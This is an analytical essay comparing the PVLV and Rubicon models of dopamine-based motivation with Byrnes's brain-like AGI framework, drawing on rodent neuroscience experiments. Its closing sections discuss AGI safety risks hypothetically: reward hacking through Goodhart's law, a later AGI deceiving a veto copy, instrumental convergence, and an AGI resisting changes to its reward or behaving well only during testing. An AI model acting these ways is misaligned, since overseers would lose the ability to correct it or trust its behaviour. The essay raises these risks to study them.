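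Trusel, Nuno-Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Punishment-Predictive Cues Guide Avoidance through Potentiation of Hypothalamus-to-Habenula Synapses*, tested whether the pathway changes with learning. Each mouse heard a ten-second tone, followed by a shock that stopped when the mouse crossed to the other half of the box. Crossing during the tone prevented the shock. The mice had 30 trials a day for five days, and were shocked on 83 per cent of trials in the first session and 13 per cent in the fifth. Control mice received similar numbers of tones and shocks, but the two were never paired.

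On the first day, the habenula responded to the shock but barely to the tone. By the fifth day, its response to the tone was significantly larger, while its response to the shock had not changed. To find out whether the habenula itself was different, the researchers stimulated hypothalamic fibres in brain slices and measured the current through two kinds of receptor, AMPA and NMDA. A higher ratio of AMPA to NMDA current usually means a stronger connection.

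| Measured 24 hours after | Ratio in control mice | Ratio in learners |
|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Session 2 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Session 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Session 4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Only the differences after the first two sessions were statistically significant. Connections from the ventral tegmental area and the entopeduncular nucleus did not change.

The habenula's response to the same input had changed, which learning upstream alone would not explain. The change seems to be on the habenula's side of the connection. When the researchers released glutamate, the transmitter these fibres use, directly onto habenula cells, the ratio was still higher in learners (1.7 against 0.6).

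The mice also seem to need the change to learn avoidance. Silencing the hypothalamic fibres during the tone impaired this learning. In another experiment, the researchers injected the habenula with an antibody that, when exposed to light, damages AMPA receptors, especially newly added ones. They switched on the light an hour after session 2. In session 3, these mice crossed during the tone 12.8 times on average, compared with 18.3 for trained mice given an inactive antibody and 3.2 for control mice.

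The treatment brought the ratio down to the level of control mice, yet nearly two-thirds of the avoidance remained, so much of what the mice had learned must have depended on something else. The strengthening had also faded by the later sessions, although the mice kept avoiding the shock. Trusel and colleagues think the strengthening helps mice learn avoidance but may not maintain it.

### What PVLV would have to change

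PVLV's connection from the hypothalamus to the habenula would need a weight that can rise and fall. However, the model may not have been built to explain the change that Trusel and colleagues found. When they gave mice tones and inescapable shocks, the ratio stayed the same. PVLV simulates only this Pavlovian kind of learning, so a fixed connection could still be correct for what it simulates.

Wang and colleagues found in mice that cues for punishment excite the habenula in Pavlovian conditioning too. *Plasticity of neuronal dynamics in the lateral habenula for cue-punishment associative learning* describes such responses in humans, other primates, rodents and fish. If these responses can develop while the hypothalamic connections stay constant, the learning behind them probably happens elsewhere, as in PVLV, where it happens in the striatum. The experiment with inescapable shocks doesn't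 test whether the striatum is the right location.

To simulate avoidance, a modeller would have to add the animal's actions and a rule that strengthens the connection only when an action can prevent the shock. A single adjustable gain would not be enough. After session 2, the ratio was about 1.7 times as high in learners as in controls. If the tone reached the habenula at a strength of 0.3 and the shock at 1, making the whole pathway 1.7 times as strong would raise the response to the tone to 0.51 and the response to the shock to 1.7. The actual response to the shock did not grow, so the tone and the shock may use different connections, or the shock may already have driven the cells close to their limit.

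The steady response to the shock is another problem for PVLV, because in the model a shock should excite the habenula less once the mouse expects it. The review *Reward and aversion encoding in the lateral habenula* reports that in monkeys the response to an air puff shrinks as the puff becomes more predictable, but in mice the response to punishment stays the same even after the cue has begun to excite the habenula. The review suggests that the habenula may represent how bad an event is, rather than how much worse it is than expected.

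A modeller could fit the mouse data by no longer subtracting the expected punishment, but the model would then also lose its relief burst unless an extra parameter separated the two effects. Fitting the monkey recordings that Mollick and colleagues used to build the model would still require the original subtraction. It is unclear whether the difference between the mouse and monkey results comes from the species, the kind of punishment or the amount of training.

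### Hypothalamic cells and cues for food

PVLV's food signal comes from the lateral hypothalamus. Sharpe, Marchant and colleagues (2017), in *Lateral Hypothalamic GABAergic Neurons Encode Reward Predictions*, studied cells in this region that release GABA, an inhibitory transmitter. They trained hungry rats with two ten-second sounds, one followed by two sugar pellets and the other by nothing. They used light to silence the cells during the sounds but not when the food arrived.

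| What the researchers silenced | When | Rats | Time spent at the food port during the food cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cells themselves | Throughout training | 16 | Less than in controls, even in a later test without silencing |
| The cells themselves | Only in a test after normal training | 16 | Less than in controls |
| Their fibres in the ventral tegmental area | Throughout training | 20 | More than in controls |

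Going by the published F statistics, silencing the cells accounted for about 29 per cent of the variation between rats in the time they spent at the port during the food cue in training. In the second experiment, it accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation in the final test. Both figures are imprecise because each group had about eight rats.

The rats went to the port as usual when the food came, and silencing did not affect how much they moved, so a simple loss of appetite or mobility does not explain the results. However, silencing the cells in the final test reduced responding to both sounds by a similar amount. Sharpe and colleagues interpret the response to the unrewarded sound as learning that had spread from the rewarded one, but the cells might also help to turn any expectation of food into a visit to the port.

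In PVLV, the hypothalamic food signal is zero until food arrives, so silencing its source during the cue should change nothing. The experiments contradict this if the GABA cells are part of what PVLV calls the lateral hypothalamus. The simplest revision would keep the food signal as it is and add a separate group of hypothalamic cells that carry learned predictions. The modeller would then have to decide whether those predictions come from the amygdala or from learning in the hypothalamus itself.

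Based on the third experiment, Sharpe and colleagues think such cells send the dopamine cells a signal of how much food to expect. Cutting off that signal would keep the prediction error large when food arrived, so the rats would go on learning. In PVLV, this signal comes from the patch cells of the ventral striatum, which would then be only one of its sources. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not record from dopamine cells. The fibres inhibit some cells in the ventral tegmental area, and if those cells were themselves inhibitory, the fibres would raise dopamine instead of lowering it.

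None of the three experiments establishes that the hypothalamus stores the association. Silencing the cells would also stop a rat from responding to the sound if they only passed on a prediction from the amygdala. Byrnes's own circuit could also explain the lasting effect of silencing during training, which looks like better evidence for storage. In that circuit, the hypothalamus and brainstem send whatever signal they used back to the predictor as its teaching signal. If silencing held that signal near zero for ten seconds on every trial, it would train the predictor to output a value near zero. The rats would then learn poorly even if all the learning took place in the amygdala.

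Recordings are ambiguous in the same way. In *Decoding Neural Circuits that Control Compulsive Sucrose-Seeking*, Nieh, Matthews and colleagues (2015) found that some cells in the lateral hypothalamus responded to cues for reward and to the unexpected omission of reward. These cells receive input from the ventral tegmental area, so their responses could have come from a region that had already learned.

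### Fear learning after reward learning

Sharpe and other colleagues (2021) reported in *Past experience shapes the neural circuits recruited for future learning* that the role of these GABA cells depends on the rat's previous training. In rats with no previous training, silencing the cells during a tone that predicted a shock had no detectable effect. In rats that had first learned that a tone predicted sugar, silencing the cells during a light made the rats slower to learn that the light predicted a shock. These rats also froze less at the light in a later test, when the cells were working normally.

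A third experiment tested whether this came from learning about food or just from spending time in the apparatus. Half the rats saw a light followed by food, and the others saw the light alone. All the rats then had fear training with a tone in a different setting. Silencing weakened the memory of the tone only in the rats that had learned about food.

The first experiment had only four silenced rats and four controls, and the third had six rats in each of its four groups. With so few animals, the lack of an effect in the untrained rats is weak evidence that the cells were irrelevant. The comparison of all four groups in the third experiment is also less convincing than its reported p-value of 0.031 suggests, because the usual two-sided calculation from the published statistic gives about 0.06. The pattern appeared in two separate experiments, which strengthens the evidence, but it needs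 a larger replication.

If this finding holds up, a fixed division of the hypothalamus into reward circuits and fear circuits would be too rigid. PVLV has separate units for rewards and punishments, and learning about one never gives a unit a new role in learning about the other. To account for the finding, a modeller would have to let reward training open a previously closed connection.

### Settings or learned weights

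Byrnes accepts that the hypothalamus can change, but he compares its plasticity to self-modifying code in the Linux operating system, which, for instance, removes debugging steps when debugging is off. A programmer has decided in advance what that code will change, when, and with what effect, whereas in machine learning nobody specifies beforehand what each weight will come to represent. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he says that, as far as he can tell, the hypothalamus and brainstem contain "little or no" learning of the machine-learning kind.

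Byrnes gives the superior colliculus as an example. It holds maps of what the animal sees, what it hears and how its eyes move, and it has to keep them aligned so that the eyes turn towards a sudden noise. If an animal wears glasses that shift the image, the maps gradually realign. Byrnes guesses that about eight adjustable numbers might be enough to realign them, though he says he doesn't know the details. He also points out that the same chemical change at a synapse could serve either kind of plasticity, so a strengthened connection in the habenula doesn't by itself show which kind is at work.

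The effect of prolonged stress fits his description well. According to *Hypothalamus-habenula potentiation encodes chronic stress experience and drives depression onset*, repeated stress strengthens the connections from the hypothalamus to the habenula in mice, and strengthening them with light was enough to change the animals' emotional state. The genome could specify a rule such as "after repeated stress, make this pathway more sensitive". The brain would need to store only one number, much like the count of fights won that makes a mouse more aggressive.

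The avoidance experiment might also fit Byrnes's description. A rule could strengthen the pathway for a day or two whenever the animal is learning to escape a danger, while other regions learn which tone to respond to. But the change would look more like machine learning if it were specific to the tone. To test this, experimenters could train a mouse with two tones, only one of which predicts a shock, and label the habenula connections that each tone activates. If only the connections for the dangerous tone strengthened, the habenula would be storing information about arbitrary sounds. If all the hypothalamic connections strengthened together, Byrnes's description would be adequate.

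Learning about food cues is the most serious challenge to Byrnes's reply. A rat can learn that almost any sound, light or place predicts food, and evolution could not have provided a separate setting for each. If hypothalamic cells store these associations, they need many adjustable connections, and more connections would let them store more. By both of Byrnes's rough tests, such a system would be a learning algorithm. His best defence is that the experiments show only that the cells are necessary, and that the associations may be stored elsewhere.

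The same distinction applies to the 2021 experiments. A single switch could implement the simple rule that the cells join in fear learning once the animal has learned about reward. But if the cells then learn which light or tone predicts a shock, the switch has turned on a learning algorithm, which need not be as simple as the switch.

Byrnes has considered an exception. Animals that become ill after eating something avoid its taste, and he accepts that this is supervised learning. He first thought that the hypothalamus or brainstem might store these memories, then decided that the cortex might instead. His broader theory would still hold if the brainstem had a specialised learning circuit, since he allows for minor exceptions. The lateral hypothalamus would be harder to call a minor exception, because the hypothalamus is central to his Steering Subsystem and its lateral part is closely involved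 in eating.

A single region could also have both hardwired and learned connections. The lateral hypothalamus, for example, might respond to food from birth and learn which cues precede it, as cells in PVLV's basolateral amygdala do. PVLV could represent this easily because it labels each connection separately, whereas Byrnes would have to divide the hypothalamus between his two subsystems.

### Unlearned responses through the amygdala

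The amygdala raises the opposite problem. Gore and colleagues (2015) labelled the basolateral amygdala cells that responded to an unconditioned stimulus, such as a foot shock, and later reactivated them with light. This produced unlearned bodily and behavioural responses without the stimulus. Reactivation could also replace the stimulus in conditioning, so a neutral cue paired with the light acquired value.

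This is good evidence for an important part of PVLV, in which particular amygdala cells respond to particular outcomes, train other connections on what a cue predicts, and already have outputs that affect the rest of the brain. The cells in the experiment did all three. But the mice were adults, so the experiment doesn't show that the cells had these outputs at birth. Even a mouse that has never had an electric shock has had falls, bites and other painful experiences it could have learned from.

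It is even uncertain whether a foot shock causes fear without learning. According to the review *The neural circuits of innate fear*, animals may instead learn from pain to fear the places and cues that accompany it. Rodents shocked as soon as they enter an unfamiliar box don't freeze there afterward, apparently because they had no time to learn what the box is like. If this interpretation is right, animals that freeze when the shock cells become active might be responding to an expected shock rather than to the shock itself.

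In PVLV, outcomes activate the basolateral amygdala directly, and it then influences the central amygdala. The review *Population imaging of internal state circuits relevant to psychiatric disease* describes experiments by Yu and colleagues in which a group of central amygdala cells responded to an unpleasant outcome and helped the animal learn fear. The response of the lateral amygdala, which is part of the basolateral complex, to the outcome depended on those cells. PVLV would therefore also need a connection from the central amygdala to the basolateral amygdala. This connection could be hardwired, so adding it would not change which parts of the model learn.

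Smell is a harder case for Byrnes. Mice avoid some odours and approach others without training. Laboratory mice avoid the smell of foxes, for example, and can't have learned to do so from foxes because they have never met one. Root and colleagues (2014) studied the cortical amygdala, which receives fibres directly from the olfactory bulb. Silencing this input disrupted both avoidance and approach, and reactivating the cells that an odour had excited reproduced the response to that odour.

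The medial amygdala also seems to contribute to unlearned fear. *Update on neurobiological mechanisms of fear*, another review, reports that fear of predators and fear of aggressive members of the same species rely on different parts of this region. But much of the circuit for the response to a predator is in Byrnes's Steering Subsystem. *Olfactory instruction for fear* (Canteras, Pavesi and Carobrez, 2015) emphasises two sites that influence unlearned fear of cat odour, one in the hypothalamus and the other in the periaqueductal gray of the midbrain. Chemically stimulating these sites can replace the odour as the unconditioned stimulus in fear conditioning.

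### Innate wiring and innate content

Learning from scratch allows the genome to connect a region to its inputs and outputs. A fixed fibre that carries food signals to the amygdala is *innate wiring into* the region, and Byrnes's theory requires such fibres because the amygdala needs teaching signals. The theory excludes *innate content*, meaning connections inside the region that turn an input into a useful output before any learning, such as amygdala connections that would trigger avoidance of fox odour on the first encounter.

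Most findings about the basolateral amygdala are compatible with innate wiring alone, if it only relays the signal for a shock. Under this reading, innate wiring connects the cells that Gore and colleagues reactivated to a response, and learning determines what else can activate those cells.

Byrnes could try the same explanation for smell. Each type of smell receptor sends its signals to its own place in the olfactory bulb, so the bulb separates many odours before the signals reach the amygdala. The cortical amygdala might only pass some of these signals on. Even then, the region fails Byrnes's criterion if its outputs make an inexperienced mouse avoid a predator's smell.

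He also suggests a different explanation for unlearned responses to odour, in which the Steering Subsystem gets its own access to smells through an obscure route from the olfactory bulb, called the necklace glomeruli, while the amygdala and other learning regions process smells separately. If this route were sufficient, silencing the input to the cortical amygdala should have left the unlearned responses intact. It did not, which counts against his explanation for the odours tested.

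Byrnes could move the cortical amygdala to the Steering Subsystem. He already suspects that the olfactory bulb is an exception, since it belongs to the cortex by its embryonic origin but may function more like the thalamus. One more exception would do little harm to such a broad theory, but it would weaken the rule that the regions that learn from scratch can be identified by their anatomical origin. PVLV would need no revision, because it models the basolateral and central amygdala but not the cortical amygdala.

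### Testing cells before the animal has learned

Byrnes identifies three difficulties with using newborn behaviour as evidence. First, the behaviour may not be real. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, or stick out their tongues at anything interesting. Second, if the behaviour is real, the baby may have learned it, perhaps in the womb. Third, if it is unlearned, the brainstem may produce it without the cortex. Byrnes cites a 2023 review by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and that researchers have often attributed behaviour to it that comes from the brainstem.

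Byrnes cites a 1982 report that infant rats without a cortex seemed to suckle normally. This suggests that the brainstem and hypothalamus are enough for suckling, but the rats still had other parts of the Learning Subsystem, so the result doesn't show that suckling can happen without that subsystem.

Some apparently innate drives also depend on experience. Sharpe and colleagues cite evidence that newborn rats do not seek water when dehydrated until they have drunk while thirsty and learned that water helps. In early experiments, stimulating the lateral hypothalamus made rats eat only if they had already eaten in the same setting. An adult rat that heads for water when a thirst circuit becomes active may therefore be using both an innate signal and a learned idea of what to do about it.

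The best test would control the animal's experience, then record or silence the relevant cells when it first encounters a new stimulus. Food is a practical choice because experimenters can raise young animals on a single liquid diet and introduce a new taste later. They would label the amygdala and striatal cells that responded when the animal first tried the new taste, then immediately examine the connections between them. If these cells were already connected more to one another than to cells for other tastes, the matching that PVLV assumes would exist before experience with that taste. If this pattern appeared only after many meals, the animal would have learned links that the model treats as fixed.

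The same approach would work on the hardwired side. Experimenters could block changes in the connections onto hypothalamic GABA cells while rats first learned about a food cue, without stopping the cells from firing. They would also have to record from the amygdala to check that it could still learn.

| Test | Result that favours innate content or upstream learning | Result that favours local learning |
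|---|---|---|
| Record amygdala cells at the first taste of a new food, then examine their outputs | Outputs already match the taste | Outputs match only after repeated tastes |
| Block changes in connections onto hypothalamic cells during food-cue training | The cells still acquire a response to the cue | The response fails to develop, although the amygdala learns the cue |
| Silence the amygdala's input to hypothalamic cells after training | Their response to the cue disappears | Much of the response remains |

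Innate circuits can mature weeks after birth, so a response missing in a very young animal might mean that the cells weren't ready. Experimenters could distinguish late maturation from learning by testing older animals that had grown up without the experience. If the response appeared at the normal age, maturation would be enough to produce it.

An animal's first encounter with an odour is especially informative. Experimenters could record the cortical amygdala, hypothalamus and brainstem during a mouse's first exposure to the odour of a predator. In other inexperienced mice, they could silence the cortical amygdala before the odour reached the nose. If the cortical amygdala responded before the steering regions did, and silencing it prevented avoidance, the mice would have had no chance to learn the response from a signal elsewhere in the brain. Byrnes would then have to accept that this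 part of the amygdala does not learn from scratch.

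## What each division would leave for the designer of an artificial agent

For an engineer, how much of the agent they have to write by hand matters much more than whether the cortical amygdala belongs to the Steering or the Learning Subsystem, because a program can put learning wherever it is useful. The handwritten work consists of choosing which outcomes count as good or bad, detecting when they happen, and turning each detection into signals that train the rest of the system. In an animal, evolution made food a good outcome, receptors on the tongue and in the gut detect it, and dopamine provides some of the training signals.

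PVLV specifies the training signals in detail, including which cells learn from bursts and which from pauses. The modeller decides what the four rewards and four punishments stand for and supplies the outcome signals directly, so the model has no detectors. In the software guide by O'Reilly and colleagues, the user picks an experiment from a menu and the program switches on the reward unit at the right step. To run extinction, the program stops switching it on.

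This is reasonable for simulating conditioning experiments, in which the experimenter also decides when the food comes. PVLV is meant as a model of dopamine and conditioning, not as a design for safe AI, so it didn't need to include detectors, but an engineer who put it into a robot would have to build them.

Byrnes sees choosing and detecting outcomes, which PVLV leaves out, as the main unsolved problems, but he leaves the step from outcome to training signal inside his black box.

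### What a programmer sets in Rubicon

O'Reilly's group has since ported PVLV to Axon, a software framework for simulating networks of spiking neurons, and built a larger model around it called Rubicon. Its agent compares possible goals, commits to one, and pursues it until it succeeds or gives up. The *Rubicon* page of the textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* describes the model as an attempt to reverse-engineer millions of years of evolution by building in the circuits that choose and maintain goals.

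The April 2025 documentation on pkg.go.dev, a reference site for software written in the Go language, lists the quantities a programmer can set. These are the main ones for motivation.

| Setting | What it controls | Default or typical value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of outcomes | How many rewards and punishments the agent can experience | The programmer chooses |
| Drive baselines | The level to which hunger, thirst and so on return over time | The programmer chooses |
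| Satisfaction | How far eating or drinking lowers a drive | The programmer chooses |
| Minimum drive | The least that a drive can count for when a reward arrives | The programmer chooses |
| Outcome weights | How much each outcome matters compared with the others | 1 for punishments, about 0.02 for time and effort |
| Overall gains | How strongly the totals for good and bad outcomes count | 2 for good, 1 for bad |
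| Threshold for giving up | The probability below which the agent never gives up | 0.5 |

Some of these choices are built into Rubicon, which always reserves one drive for curiosity and counts time and effort as costs. The programmer adds everything else.

The model multiplies each reward by the current strength of the matching drive. It then adds the results and compresses the total into a range from 0 to 1:

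S = the sum of (weight × reward × drive)

Value = 1 − 1 / (1 + 2 × S)

The 2 is the default gain. With all weights and rewards set to 1, the formula gives the following values.

| What arrives | Drive | S | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Hunger at 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Food | Hunger at 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Food | Hunger at 0, no minimum drive | 0 | 0 |
| Food and water together | Hunger and thirst both at 1 | 2 | 0.80 |

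A full agent therefore gets little or no reward from food, whereas reward in the 2020 model didn't depend on need. Multiplying by a drive still can't switch salt between rewarding and punishing, but a programmer could enter salt as both a reward and a punishment and let the agent's need for sodium shift the balance between them.

It is less clear how hunger affects the dopamine response to a food cue. The model calculates this response as the central amygdala's evidence for reward minus its evidence for punishment, multiplied by 0.75. The formula includes no drive, so hunger can change the result only by changing the amygdala's activity. But the amygdala also registers a reward when the matching drive is inactive, which lets a full agent learn where food is, much as Byrnes's salt predictor learns in a sated animal.

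### The habenula and the decision to give up

In the 2020 model, the habenula was a unit that combined six kinds of signal. Rubicon replaces it with equations that run at the start of each trial. They raise dopamine if more reward arrives than the ventral striatum predicted, and lower it if less arrives or if the bad outcomes outweigh the good ones. The programmer sets the gains and thresholds in these equations, and the agent's experience changes only the predictions that go into them.

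The same step of the program also determines whether the agent abandons its goal. It adds up reasons to continue and reasons to give up, based on how the expected reward compares with the cost, whether the reward should have come by now, and whether the agent is still getting closer. The probability of giving up is then:

P = 1 / (1 + continue / give up)

If the total for continuing is 3 and for giving up is 1, P is 0.25, which is below the threshold, so the agent continues. If the totals are reversed, P is 0.75, and the agent usually gives up. Giving up also lowers dopamine, so the agent learns to expect less from that goal next time. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience compares this drop in dopamine to disappointment and cites considerable evidence that the lateral habenula is critical to the decision to give up in animals.

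A designer could use these settings to make an agent quicker to drop demanding goals, but the agent could still pursue the wrong ones.

Byrnes thinks it quite plausible that developers will use an automated search to tune learning rates and the relative strengths of innate drives, instead of setting every one by hand. But the search needs a score to compare the agents it tries, so somebody still has to define good behaviour and measure it.

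### An agent in a maze

Like PVLV, Rubicon does not detect outcomes itself. The programmer's simulation has to call a function that specifies which outcome has occurred and how large it is, and the model then processes that input.

pkg.go.dev's *BOA = BG, OFC, ACC* describes a working example, a project named after the basal ganglia and two areas of the frontal cortex. A simulated rodent in a maze with several arms can turn left or right, walk forward, or consume what it finds. A cue at the start of each arm signals what is at the end, and some arms are longer or steeper than others. When the rodent consumes something in the right place, the environment generates a reward that depends on the rodent's drives and how much effort it has exerted. Detection is easy here because the program that runs the maze already has the food's location.

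The programmer also supplies a simple instinct to get the agent started. The agent turns until it sees a cue that matches its current drive, then walks forward and consumes whatever is there. Until it has learned about the cues, it approaches them at random. The simulated cortex gradually learns this behaviour and takes over from the instinct.

The project was unfinished when this description was written, and the remaining work included parts of the instinct and a reward that "is not discounted properly". The description lists statistics for checking whether the agent approaches suitable cues and keeps its goal in mind, but gives no success rates. Even a perfect score would be of little use to a safety researcher, because the agent has only four actions and can get the reward signal only by consuming what it finds. The maze can test whether the agent pursues the outcomes it is given, but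 not whether a more capable agent would find ways to earn reward that its designer did not intend.

### Why detecting human flourishing is harder than detecting sugar

Byrnes describes a future brain-like AGI as having a "reward function slot" in its source code, where programmers can put whatever they want. But they can refer only to things the program can already recognise. Sugar on the tongue is easy to reward, because a fixed circuit can treat the signal from a sugar receptor as good. A battery gauge might serve the same purpose in a robot.

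No sensor measures human flourishing. An AGI that had learned a lot about people might well have a concept of it, but the programmer would have the same trouble referring to that concept as to the concept of curing Alzheimer's disease. The concept could also change as the AGI kept learning.

A designer could reward something easier to measure, such as smiling faces on a camera. But an AGI might then get more smiles in ways that don't benefit people. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once someone tries hard to maximise it. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues that the problem comes with the ability to find creative solutions, because no principled line separates a clever solution from a loophole. If a programmer rewards an AI for removing every memory leak from a file, the AI can earn the reward by deleting all the code.

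Large language models seem to be a counterexample, since they usually understand what such a request means. Byrnes replies that they learned mainly by imitating human writing, whereas a brain-like AGI would work out for itself how to get reward. He thinks that what makes language models fairly obedient also limits their ability to go beyond what people already know. This is a good reason not to assume that a brain-like AGI would be equally obedient. A language model might still serve as the detector that judges whether a situation is good for people, but the AGI would then search for whatever the model scored highly, including situations it scored highly by mistake.

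People could also do the judging themselves, but they would be slow, and an AGI's thoughts would be far harder to grade than its actions. Byrnes compares the task to judging how the chess player Magnus Carlsen is doing from a printout of the connections in his brain. A reader of his series objected that human judges wouldn't need to read the raw thoughts, because the brain's Steering Subsystem receives only the outputs of thought assessors. People could train assessors to predict things that humans understand, such as the future climate. Byrnes agreed and revised his text.

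This helps, but an assessor needs to learn what happened after each prediction. When a brain wrongly predicts sugar, the tongue corrects it within seconds, but if an assessor wrongly predicts that a plan will be good for humanity, the correction may come only after the AGI has carried out the plan. People could train the assessor on smaller, safer cases, but they would then rely on it in situations unlike any it had learned from. The reader who made the suggestion also doubted that anyone could list all the predictions people would need.

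### Controlled AGI

Byrnes calls one route to a solution *controlled AGI*. The designer chooses a particular motivation, such as wanting to do what a supervisor intends, and tries to give the AGI that motivation and no dangerous ones. The designer could, for example, let the AGI learn about the world first, then find the relevant concept inside the AGI and make it rewarding.

To find the concept, the designer would need interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network represent. Byrnes supports this research but doubts that it can solve the problem alone, for four reasons:

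- Some learned knowledge may be hard to put into words, such as the thousands of habits that make a salesperson charismatic.
- Even if people can understand one entry in the AGI's model of the world, there may be millions.
- The AGI will continue to learn, so yesterday's analysis may be out of date.
- A company that keeps pausing its AGI to examine it may lose to one that doesn't.

The first two reasons are weaker objections to a plan that needs to locate only one concept. The designer could ignore most of the salesperson's habits and look for whatever becomes active when the AGI reads or thinks about its supervisor's wishes. But continued learning is a serious problem for this plan too, because the concept could change after the designer has made it rewarding. A slightly wrong concept might also work well in familiar situations and fail only when the AGI considers something new.

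The AGI's other desires may change as well. Byrnes compares the designer to a newly elected president who sincerely wants to avoid corruption. The president can let an honest accountant see all their bank accounts and meet regularly with a trustworthy friend, but can't guarantee what they themselves will want later. Likewise, an AGI that is helpful today could come to want something else after six months of reading new books and having new ideas.

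One response is to keep a copy of the early AGI and let it veto some of the later version's decisions. Byrnes considers this reasonable, perhaps even good. But the later version might learn to deceive the copy, or it might have improved, and then the veto would hold it back. The copy might help if it only had to approve a few major decisions, which people could also examine. It would help much less with small changes that nobody thought to submit for approval.

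Even a correctly installed motivation can lead an AGI to use dangerous means. AIs with very different goals might all seek money, influence and continued operation, because these are useful for many goals. This tendency is called instrumental convergence, and Byrnes traces it to preferences about how the world will be weeks, months or years from now. Programmers could try to build an AGI without such preferences, but he thinks it would achieve little and soon lose out to a competitor's AGI that had them.

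Byrnes also rejects the opposite claim, that any powerful AGI must care only about future results. People have mixed preferences. A scientist may want to cure a disease and also want not to lie to a colleague today, even when a lie would speed up the work. A designer could aim for a similar mixture, but would have to ensure that the AGI stays honest even when the cure is close and a lie would help. Byrnes's argument shows that such a mixture is possible, but not how to keep it stable in an AGI that is still learning.

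### Social-instinct AGI

Byrnes calls the other route *social-instinct AGI*. Researchers would work out which innate circuits give people compassion, guilt and a sense of fairness, then build similar circuits into the AGI's Steering Subsystem instead of choosing a specific goal. The AGI would develop its particular values through experience, as a child does. It would be less predictable than a controlled AGI is meant to be, but researchers would at least be copying a design that sometimes works in people.

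The idea depends on his claim that even a desire for justice ultimately comes from the hypothalamus and brainstem. One of his arguments is that without those regions the cortex could learn only how the world is, and that nobody can derive how the world ought to be from that alone. He acknowledges that some philosophers disagree, but his example of MuZero without a reward doesn't depend on who is right.

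He also cites experiments showing that small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus organise aggression, and that others organise parenting and social behaviour. He fully expects the same to be true of people. These experiments make innate circuits for social behaviour plausible, but finding the cells that trigger parenting doesn't explain how the brain recognises that another person is suffering, and an engineer would need to know both.

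The detection problem therefore remains, since a hardwired circuit can't refer to a friend's disappointment any more than to human flourishing. But most people come to care about their friends' disappointments, so evolution must have solved some version of the problem. If thought assessors are the solution, researchers could study how people's assessors learn and try to reproduce the process.

Human social feelings also seem to depend on more than visible behaviour. People can feel guilty about a lie that nobody will ever discover. A reward based only on what a supervisor observes can't produce this guilt directly, because an honest agent and a successful liar would receive the same reward. It may also teach an agent to hide its mistakes. A steering system that receives signals about what the agent is thinking could respond to the intention to lie, if its thought assessors recognise it correctly.

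Human instincts also produce jealousy, spite and cruelty. Designers could try to leave these out, but doing so might damage the instincts they want to keep. For example, the circuit that makes people want others' approval might contribute to both kindness and the pursuit of status. Researchers can't tell how separable these motives are until they know how the circuits work.

An AGI would also grow up very differently from a child. Byrnes answers a related objection, that intelligence requires a body, by pointing to Christopher Nolan, an acclaimed author and poet who had quadriplegia all his life. Byrnes adds that programmers can simulate a body or hormones if they turn out to matter. This is a good reply about intelligence, but it is less informative about kindness. Nolan grew up among people, and social instincts may need years of ordinary human company to develop as they usually do. These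 instincts also evolved among individuals of roughly equal power, and people who gain great power over others do not always treat them well.

The January 2026 revision of Byrnes's series presents "reward function design" as a research priority, alongside understanding how human social instincts work. Neither is yet a design that someone could implement, and Byrnes still calls it an open problem to find code that would make an AGI care whether people live or die.

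### How much control the fixed part gives

O'Reilly's textbook, Computational Cognitive Neuroscience, says that the motivational system provides the "outer loop of learning and control" and compares its function to backpropagation, the method that trains most current AI systems. Both direct learning throughout a large network, but backpropagation calculates a separate correction for every connection, whereas a burst of dopamine sends much the same signal to many connections at once. How the burst changes each connection depends on what was active at the time, so the designer of the reward has only indirect control over what the network learns.

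Suppose a hungry Rubicon agent has learned that a light predicts food worth 0.67, and the designer then sets food's weight to zero. The light's learned connections don't change, so the next time it comes on, it still causes a burst of dopamine and the agent still goes to look for food. Dopamine falls and the agent begins to learn otherwise only when the food turns out to be worth nothing. If a tone has already gained value from the light through second-order conditioning, it keeps that value until the agent has relevant experience with the tone too.

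Even a long period without reward may not erase the old learning. In PVLV, the original connections largely survive extinction, and O'Reilly and colleagues describe reinstatement in animals. After extinction has apparently removed a response to a cue, giving the animal the food reward again without the cue can bring the response back, often very strongly. An artificial agent that learned in a similar way might seem to have lost an unwanted desire, but the desire could return when the old reward did.

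Byrnes's scheme would give the designer faster control over some desires. If the designer changed the value of salt, any plan predicted to lead to salt would immediately become more or less attractive. But the assessor that predicts valence learns from the Steering Subsystem's past judgments, and the Steering Subsystem often defers to it. A plan that was given a high value under the old settings could therefore remain attractive until experience corrected the assessor's prediction.

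A designer could check the agent's behaviour after each change and correct the reward again. This works with a rat in a maze, which can't understand what the experimenter is doing. Byrnes warns that this trial and error becomes unsafe with a very capable AGI. If the AGI cares about the future, it may realise that a new reward would change what it wants and try to prevent the change, much as most parents would refuse a drug that would make them stop loving their children. It might also behave well during testing so that nobody sees a reason to intervene.

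No brain-like AGI exists in which to test this concern, and Byrnes describes the brain's learning method as a variation on reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented. Researchers could, however, measure the simpler delay in the arm maze. They would train the agent to want food and water, set the weight for food to zero, and count how many times it still chose the food arms. They could then restore the reward briefly to see whether the old preference came back faster than it first developed. Comparing an agent trained briefly with one trained for much longer would show whether the reward is easier to change early in training than late.
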